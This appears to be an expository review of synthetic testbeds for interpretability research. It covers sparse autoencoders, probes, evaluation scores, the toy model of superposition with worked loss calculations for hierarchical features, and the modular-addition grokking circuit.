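# Synthetic Datasets for Testing Interpretability Methods: Hierarchical Structure and the Limits of Simple Toy Models

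## What a synthetic testbed is and what it must provide

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. Much of it consists of looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names an animal". Researchers have several methods for finding features, but nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so they can't check a method's answers against it. With a synthetic dataset, the researcher writes the procedure that produces the data, and therefore knows the factors behind every sample and can check whether the method recovers them. A testbed consists of the dataset, any network trained on it, and the scores computed from it.

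### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

Each layer of a language model turns the piece of text it is processing into a list of numbers, the activations, usually several hundred to several thousand long. One can treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Most feature-finding methods assume that a feature is a direction in that space: when the feature is present, the activations shift along its direction, and they shift further when the feature is stronger. On this assumption an activation vector is a sum,

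$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j ,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. Models seem to fit in more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, and the overlap makes the sum hard to take apart by inspection.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to take it apart. Its encoder maps the activation vector to a longer list of numbers, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each entry of $z$ is one SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction, a candidate for the direction of some true feature. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

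$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the activations of the SAE latents and so penalises using many of them at once. Some newer designs drop the second term and fix the sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each input. The average number of active entries is called L0.

The true directions $f_j$ do not appear in this loss. SAE researchers hope that good reconstruction from a few active latents will force the learned directions to match the true ones, but on a language model they cannot check this directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and each SAE returned 73,728 directions. Repeating the training does not settle which of them are real.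 Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama-3-8B from different random starting weights shared only about 30% of their directions. If each SAE had simply recovered the model's own features, the SAEs would have learned the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a synthetic study can compare an SAE with the directions that generated the data, whereas a language-model study has to support its interpretation of each feature by other means.

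Unlike an SAE, a linear probe needs labels for the property being studied, such as the sentiment of each sentence. The researcher fits a linear model that predicts these labels from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new data, the activations encode the property linearly, and the probe's weights give a direction for it. Probes cannot discover a property that nobody labelled, but this hardly matters on synthetic data, because the generating procedure supplies a label for every factor. Probes are therefore a useful benchmark for SAEs, because any factor that a probe can predict but an SAE misses was linearly encoded in the activations.

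A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information observable in activations from information that the network causally uses. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### Three kinds of ground truth

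"Ground truth" has three meanings in this work, and a testbed may supply one and leave the others unknown. It can mean the latent variables of the data (the hidden factors in the generating procedure), the feature directions in a network's activations, or the mechanism (the computation that leads from the network's input to its output). The field's vocabulary does not clearly separate these meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions and components of circuits, while the neighbouring field of causal representation learning starts from latent factors that generate the data.

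*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model and trained only on lists of moves to continue games of Othello legally. The rules of Othello determine the board after every move, so the researchers knew the exact value of each latent variable, which was whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes for those three states did poorly, and only non-linear probes could recover the board state.

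*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found the reason. Linear probes for black, white and empty levelled off at about 75% accuracy, against about 62% for guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game. When the squares were relabelled as mine, yours and empty, from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a direction that tracks "mine" cannot by itself separate the two colours. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these directions by pushing the activations along them to flip a square. The predicted moves then fitted the altered board with 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the push. A researcher who knew the colour of every square at every move would therefore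 still have looked for the wrong directions.

Finding the right directions also did not reveal how the network computes legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves complete in an earlier layer than the full board. This suggests that the network uses a second, simpler route in addition to working out the board and deriving the legal moves from it. Successful interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from Makelov and colleagues, in which editing a direction changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit.

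The difficulty persists in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Although the data and task were fully known, the group found 85 sub-networks that compute the function perfectly on their own, and each allowed about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervention. Both matched the network's internal states perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that stricter criteria might reduce these numbers. But a testbed for methods that look for mechanisms evidently needs a network whose mechanism the designer built in, not just a task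 with a known solution.

Designers of testbeds therefore have to choose which ground truth to supply, such as the feature directions in the activations or the latent variables behind the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of 16,384 artificial features, doesn't use a neural network. It draws the feature directions at random and adds them up into artificial activations, so there is no mechanism to find. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) generates inputs and target values from a fractal model from statistical physics, then trains a network on them. The latent variables are known, and probes are used to look for the directions that represent them in the network.

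Whether a testbed uses artificial activations or a trained network affects what a failure means. When an SAE fails on artificial activations, the fault lies with the SAE or its training, since the features are directions by construction. When it fails on a trained network, the network may not have represented the latent variables as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their test on artificial activations a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. A pass is weaker evidence, because a real model may have structure that nobody thought to include in the testbed.

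### Explained variance, MCC and F1

The commonest score for an SAE needs no ground truth. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2} .$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the average.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions, so using it to measure feature recovery requires knowing the true ones. The first step is to compute the absolute cosine similarity between each SAE latent's direction and each true feature's direction, which is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. The MCC is the average similarity under the one-to-one pairing of latents and features that maximizes total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopted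 the measure from independent component analysis, an older family of techniques for separating mixed signals. Because the average covers only matched pairs, an SAE with far fewer latents than there are features can score well while missing most of the features.

F1 measures how well an SAE latent's firings match the presence of a true feature, not how closely their directions align. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average it over all SAE latents.

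A small example shows how these scores can disagree. Suppose the true features are animal, dog and bird, and they point along the three axes of a three-dimensional space. Animal always has strength 3, and dog and bird have strength 4 when present. Dogs and birds are animals, so neither feature occurs without the animal feature. The SAE has three latents, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8).

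| Sample | True features and strengths | Activations | SAE latent that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unspecified animal | animal 3 | (3, 0, 0) | A, at 3 |
| A dog | animal 3, dog 4 | (3, 4, 0) | B, at 5 |
| A bird | animal 3, bird 4 | (3, 0, 4) | C, at 5 |

Five times (0.6, 0.8, 0) is (3, 4, 0), and the other rows work the same way, so reconstruction is exact and explained variance is 1. In the best matching, A is paired with animal at similarity 1, B with dog at 0.8 and C with bird at 0.8, which gives an MCC of 0.87. B and C fire exactly when their features are present, so each has an F1 of 1. A fires only when an animal is present, so its precision is 1, but it fires on only one of the three samples that contain an animal. If the three samples are equally common, A's recall is one third and its F1 is 0.5. The mean F1 is then 0.83.

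The SAE's loss favors the wrong directions, because they reconstruct the samples as well as the true ones and have a lower penalty. With the true directions, the SAE latents' activations would add up to 3, 7 and 7 on the three samples, an average of 5.67. With the wrong directions, they add up to 3, 5 and 5, an average of 4.33. Researchers call this error "feature absorption". The SAE latent for the general feature fails to activate where a more specific latent has taken over its content.

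Song and colleagues rely on a theorem that gives conditions under which such an error cannot happen. The theorem concerns sparse codes, which are lists of strengths with at most $k$ non-zero entries. It requires that no two different sparse codes produce the same activations, a property called the spark condition, and that the data contain a sufficiently varied set of codes. Any two dictionaries of directions that meet the spark condition and reproduce such data exactly with sparse codes must then agree, up to the order and scaling of the directions. In the animal case, the true directions and the SAE's directions both meet the spark condition and reproduce the data, yet they disagree, so the data must lack the required variety. The version of the theorem that Song and colleagues use requires 18 suitable codes for three features taken two at a time. The table has three codes, with fixed strengths,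 and never shows a dog without an animal. A hierarchy always excludes some combinations of features from the data, which removes some of the variety the theorem requires.

Song and colleagues' own test has no hierarchy. They placed 16 random features in eight dimensions and activated three at random for each sample. A TopK SAE, given the correct number of latents and the correct $k$, reached an MCC of 0.97, and a standard SAE reached 0.63. The 0.63 somewhat overstates the standard SAE's performance, because two random directions in eight dimensions already have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.29, and the matching step then picks the most favourable pairs.

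In larger tests, SAEs have explained most of the variance in the data while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. About 20 were active per sample, and the features ranged from common to extremely rare. All four SAE designs they trained reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

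On real models, explained variance can also mislead because of a few enormous activation values, as Delisle and Tan found. When one direction carries a share $w_1$ of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

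Scores based on ground truth also allow SAEs to be compared with probes. On SynthSAEBench, the best SAE design reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while linear (logistic) probes trained on the same synthetic activations reached 0.974 over the 4,096 most frequent features. Probes have the advantage of labels, but their score shows that the SAEs' lower score was not due to information missing from the activations.

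### What to ask of the data

A dataset can come with a perfectly known truth and still be a poor test, if its structure is nothing like that of the data on which real networks train. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson collect four properties that researchers attribute to natural data:

- **Sparsity.** Any one concept that helps to predict text is absent from most texts, and two such concepts coincide more rarely still.
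- **Hierarchy.** People sort the world into classes with subclasses and wholes with parts, and larger SAEs tend to split a broad concept into narrower ones, as one would expect if language models had learned that nesting.
- **Low intrinsic dimension.** Learning an arbitrary continuous function of $d$ variables to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ samples, which is hopeless when $d$ is in the hundreds, so data from which people and machines do learn must vary in far fewer independent ways than their raw format allows.
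- **Power-law frequencies.** A few words are very common and a long tail of words is rare, and the errors of neural networks shrink as a power of the amount of training data, which a similar long tail of concepts would explain.

The evidence for these properties is uneven. We can count words directly, whereas the case for low intrinsic dimension is mostly an argument about what would be impossible without it. The properties are also hard to tell apart by their effects. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson note that sparsity, hierarchy and low intrinsic dimension can each produce power-law improvement with more data, so we can't tell from the improvement curve alone which of them is responsible.

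Hierarchies can be taxonomic or compositional. A taxonomic hierarchy is made of "is-a" relations between sets of samples. For example, a mountain bike is a bicycle and a bicycle is a vehicle, so the set of mountain bikes lies inside the set of bicycles. A compositional hierarchy is made of "has-a" relations between the parts of a single sample, such as a bicycle that has wheels, which in turn have spokes.

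Taxonomic and compositional hierarchies produce different patterns in the data. In a taxonomic hierarchy, the narrower class never occurs without the broader one, as with "mountain bike" and "bicycle", whereas in a compositional hierarchy a part such as a wheel often occurs without a bicycle. The animal case above is taxonomic, and so is the hierarchy in SynthSAEBench, where a child feature has strength zero whenever its parent does. Grammars, which build sentences from phrases and phrases from words, are compositional, and Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson observe that researchers have studied them much more than taxonomic hierarchies as models of data. An SAE that handles one kind of hierarchy may still fail on the other.

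The researcher adds three more requirements. The first is the known truth, in whichever of its three senses the method under test requires.

A synthetic testbed must also be scalable. Korznikov and colleagues point out that synthetic tests have typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models have 32 to 256 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Training at realistic sizes takes a lot of data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train each SAE on 200 million samples, which is practical only because their generator produces hundreds of thousands of samples per second on one GPU.

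The last requirement is analytical tractability, meaning that one can derive the dataset's properties, or even what a network will learn from it, without measuring them. Independent features make this easy. In the simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, 3,200 features each fire with probability 0.00625, so an average of 20 are active per sample.

Hierarchy complicates this calculation. If a child feature can fire only alongside its parent, its rate is multiplied by the parent's rate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for this by dividing by the parent's rate in advance. They say the correction is only approximate once they add mutually exclusive siblings and correlations between features, so the true firing rates have to be measured. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson try to include hierarchy without losing exact values by using a percolation model, because physicists long ago derived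 the sizes and shapes of its clusters exactly. Those results describe only the data, so Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson still had to train a network and probe it to find out what it had learned.

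## Independent sparse features: the toy model of superposition

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to identify a network's features from its neurons. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, would explain this. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. If every feature is rarely active, two features are even more rarely active together, and the benefit of representing extra features may outweigh the occasional error.

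*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of superposition in a neural network, after researchers had suspected it for some years. The network was small enough to draw and was trained on synthetic data whose features are sparse and independent.

### The data and the network

Each sample is a list of $n$ feature strengths, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Feature $i$ has strength zero with probability $S$, and otherwise its strength is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whether one feature is active has no bearing on the others. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

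$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, the biases. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the $m$-dimensional space. Training lowers the weighted squared error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

in which the importance $I_i$ stands for how much feature $i$ would matter to a real network's task.

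This model supplies ground truth in all three senses. The latent variables are the inputs, the feature directions are the columns of $W$, and the mechanism is a single matrix, which the network applies once directly and once as its transpose. A column's length is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features.

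### From dedicated dimensions to shared ones

In the simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues gave the network two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At sparsity $S = 0.8$, it represented the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At $S = 0.9$, it represented all five as a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at high sparsity. A version without the final ReLU kept the top five features at every level of sparsity, as would principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance.

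The loss shows why the ReLU matters. If exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of that feature is

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap $W_j \cdot W_i$, positive or negative, would add to the loss. With it, a negative overlap produces a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct output for an inactive feature. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps in the same way. This holds only when a single feature is active. As $S$ approaches 1, samples with two or more active features contribute less and less to the loss, so superposition adds little to it.

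Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and asked what fraction of a dimension each feature received. Their measure can be written as

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2. Across levels of sparsity, the scores clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions).

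They warned that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Later theory accounts for it, at least within the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) assumes that the network uses its dimensions fully, which trained models come close to doing. It then proves that the features divide into groups, each in its own subspace perpendicular to the others, and that the features in a group spread evenly over their subspace.

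### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one dimension, a network can represent only the first feature, represent only the second, or put both on the same line in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times the first's, as well as how often both features were active. The trained networks switched abruptly between these solutions, and comparing formulas for each solution's loss also predicted abrupt switches. When the two features are equally important, the switch to representing both is easy to derive by hand.

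Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. For opposite directions, set $W = (1, -1)$ and the biases to zero, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the output for the stronger feature is too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker one is zero. The squared error is then $2\min(x_1, x_2)^2$. For two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\min(x_1,x_2)^2$ averages 1/6, so the error averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, which makes the expected loss

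$$\frac{p^2}{3}.$$

The alternative is to keep only the first feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, and to use the bias to output a constant guess for the second. The best guess is the second feature's average, $p/2$, and the expected loss is its variance:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Sharing has the lower loss when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, or $p < 4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.0033 for sharing and 0.0308 for dropping the second feature, about nine times as much. Without the ReLU, using these opposite directions would give a loss of $2p/3$, which is higher than the loss from dropping at every $p$. The 4/7 threshold comes from comparing two fixed arrangements, but a trained network can also adjust its biases and the lengths of its columns, so it may switch at a somewhat different point.

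Now suppose that the second feature (the child) occurs only when the first (its parent) does, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The child is active with probability $q$, and the two strengths remain independent of each other. The two features collide whenever the child is active, so placing them in opposite directions gives a loss of $q/3$. Dropping the child gives a loss of $q/3 - q^2/4$, which is lower for every $q$ above zero, however rare the child is.

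Representing two features in opposite directions adds an expected loss of $c/3$, where $c$ is the probability that both are active in the same sample. For independent features $c$ is $p^2$, and for a parent and child it is $q$, the largest value it can take. For siblings that exclude each other, such as "dog" and "bird", $c$ is zero, so sharing a dimension adds no loss. A taxonomic hierarchy thus makes this arrangement useless for some pairs of features and ideal for others, so sparsity alone no longer predicts which features will share a dimension.

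The network can achieve a lower loss on a parent and child by pointing them partly the same way. Suppose the parent is active in 20% of samples and the child in 10%. The loss is then 0.033 for opposite directions, 0.031 for dropping the child, and 0.020 for the best blended direction, which is the first principal component. But a network that blends the two features doesn't fully separate them, so a strong parent raises the output for the child even when the child is absent.

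Elhage and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained networks on dependent features. Some sets of features were either all active or all inactive, while others were mutually exclusive, so only one could be active at a time. Linked features took perpendicular directions when there was enough room, lay side by side when there was less, and merged into their principal component when there was less still. Mutually exclusive features tended to point in opposite directions. A taxonomic hierarchy requires a feature that implies another without the reverse, and neither kind of data contains one. Elhage and colleagues said they were far from a comprehensive theory of features that differ in frequency or importance, or that depend on each other.

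### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

The 2022 paper proposed three responses to superposition: train networks that don't use it, find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two. The second led to SAEs. If a network's activations are sparse sums of many directions, one can stack the activation vectors for many inputs into a matrix $H$ and look for matrices $A$ and $B$ such that $H \approx AB$ and $A$ is mostly zeros. The rows of $B$ are the candidate directions, and the nonzero entries in each row of $A$ mark which of them are active on one input. Mathematicians already knew this problem as sparse coding or dictionary learning. An SAE is one way to solve it, using an encoder that computes the sparse code in a single step.

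Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that SAEs entered mainstream interpretability research less than a year after the toy model. They describe two kinds of evidence that supported the move to real networks. Sparse codes compressed real activations more efficiently than PCA or random control directions did, and people found SAE latents easier to interpret than the output of earlier unsupervised methods. The premise came from the toy model, which showed that ordinary training can produce sparse features in overlapping directions. The toy model could not show that an SAE would find those directions, and Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs later missed most of the features in their test even though the features were independent.

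The model also made superposition measurable. The sum of the squared column lengths, divided by $m$, gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means features share dimensions.

More recent work uses the toy model to test methods that explain a network's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a method for splitting a trained network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on the toy model, where the correct answer is known. The method should return one matrix per feature, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere, because the network needs a column only when the corresponding feature is active.

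### Adversarial examples, phases and dead SAE latents

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to these inputs, because an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once, and the small interferences add up to a large error. In their toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

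Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and a stronger attack, which could change each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from fully dense to 10% active. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In the comparison they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

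Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the first result has a weakness, because changing the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition. They argue that the change in inputs should work against the trend they found. The second result avoids much of the problem because it compares networks trained at the same sparsity.

Gorton and Lewis could not repeat these measurements on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, because its true features are unknown. They used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a stand-in, and found that at the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of the classifier more accurately. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust classifier's activations vary in fewer directions, making them easier to reconstruct.

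Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, scaled the model up to 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 are active per sample, and varied the width $m$. In narrow networks the features divided into two groups, one with columns of similar length and one with columns near zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width grew, the represented share rose smoothly until it reached 100% at a critical width. With $\bar E$ features active on average, this width grows as

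$$m^* \sim \bar E \log\frac{n}{\bar E}.$$

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265, and the true width differs from it by a constant factor. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

The derivation follows the same logic as the two-feature case. An unrepresented feature adds an amount to the loss proportional to its firing probability $p$, regardless of the width $m$. A represented feature adds roughly $p\bar E/m$, up to a logarithmic factor, because only the other features active at the same time, about $\bar E$ of them, interfere with it. Setting the two amounts equal gives the formula for the critical width. Below the critical width, the total loss hardly depends on $m$, and above it the loss falls as $1/m$. Guo and colleagues derived these results by treating the overlaps between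 directions as random noise, and the predictions matched the trained networks well. Predicting the loss at this scale apparently does not require modeling pentagons and tetrahedra. Guo and colleagues also kept the features independent but tried firing probabilities that follow a power law, one of the properties that researchers attribute to natural data. The most frequent features then acquired directions first, the critical width rose and the loss fell.

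A third group kept the independent-feature style of data but dropped the trained network. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) investigated why many SAE latents never activate on any input. With the same SAE settings, the share of these dead latents ranges from almost none on the language model GPT-2 to over 70% on the protein model AlphaFold3. The group built artificial activations from 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active per sample, then added a constant offset to one dimension.

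The offset is what they were testing. Write $\mu$ for the average activation vector and $w_i$ for the encoder weights of SAE latent $i$. Before training, the input to that latent is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where the first term is the same for every sample. If it is negative enough, no sample can make the latent fire. A latent that never fires also receives no gradient on its encoder weights, so training can't repair them directly. Let $\gamma$ be the size of the average vector divided by the size of the typical variation around it. Simon and colleagues derived the share of latents that start out dead for this reason as

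$$\Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 test samples. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and about 42% at $\gamma = 20$, and the synthetic results followed it closely. In a TopK SAE further latents die because they never rank among the $k$ largest, and these too increased with $\gamma$.

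Simon and colleagues then computed $\gamma$ for 454 model-layer pairs from real models. Its rank correlation with the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents whose input is always negative and 0.89 for those outranked in TopK selection. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced initial deaths on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Some layers still had dead latents because their activations varied mostly in a few directions. The synthetic data left out this second cause, which made the effect of the offset easy to identify.

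### What the model leaves out

Independence is the assumption that most clearly conflicts with real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that concepts which occur together in the data tend to fire together in the network, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies how such correlations change the arrangement of features. Theorists often keep the assumption because their calculations depend on it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), which derives how superposition distorts comparisons between two networks, assumes independent latent variables with equal variance. It notes that real features co-occur but says its qualitative conclusions should still hold. That may be right for comparisons between networks, but in the parent-and-child calculation a single dependence reverses a qualitative conclusion.

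The model also has no hierarchy, and its task is only to copy the input. Elhage and colleagues went one step beyond copying with a network that computes the absolute value of each feature. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, but the network did it for more features than that would allow. A language model has to combine features to predict the next word, so how much harm it does to confuse two features depends on what later layers do with them. Greenspan and colleagues add that the toy model equates features with directions, and so probably misses features that are non-linear or depend on context.

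These omissions can be defended because a toy model is meant to isolate one cause. Elhage and colleagues could raise the sparsity $S$, hold everything else fixed, and watch superposition appear. If the data had also contained correlations and a hierarchy, it would have been harder to attribute the change to sparsity. Greenspan and colleagues recommend the same approach, starting with a toy model that can be analysed and then scaling up whatever looks promising, though they say toy models lose their value if the insights don't transfer to realistic settings. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry.

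This defence works well for claims about what is possible, but less well for numerical thresholds. Sparsity and a ReLU are enough to produce superposition, and making the data more realistic cannot change that. But the switch at $p = 4/7$ vanished when one feature depended on the other. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption when they derive the critical width, treating interference as random noise from unrelated features. If related features usually occur together, the noise will not average out in the same way, and the critical width could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

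## Algorithmic tasks and networks with known circuits

The toy model of superposition only copies its input, and its whole mechanism is one matrix. Some interpretability methods look for circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, together with the connections between them. Testing these methods requires a network that does more than copy its input and whose computation is already known. Researchers either train a network on a small task and work out by hand what it learned, or build a known computation into the network.

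Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and keeps an activation vector for each position. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately.

### Modular addition

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

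The network had learned to add by rotation. It places each number $a$ on a circle by representing it as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Call the angles of the two inputs $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers combine them with the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

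With a single $k$, the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the waves together. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the input weights, and the later layers used five of them. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. A weighted sum of the five predicted waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

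The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the MLP affects the output made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

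Because the group knew the mechanism, they could also follow it during training. The rotation circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers.

The known answer in this testbed itself comes from an interpretation, and for a closely related task the first interpretation was incomplete. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies equally, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the choice of transform. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents.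 Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When analysed by exponent, the network's input weights are sparse again, and the network multiplies by adding exponents. Whether a representation looks sparse therefore depends on the coordinates used to examine it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other group operations, had already noted that the ordinary Fourier transform is specific to addition.

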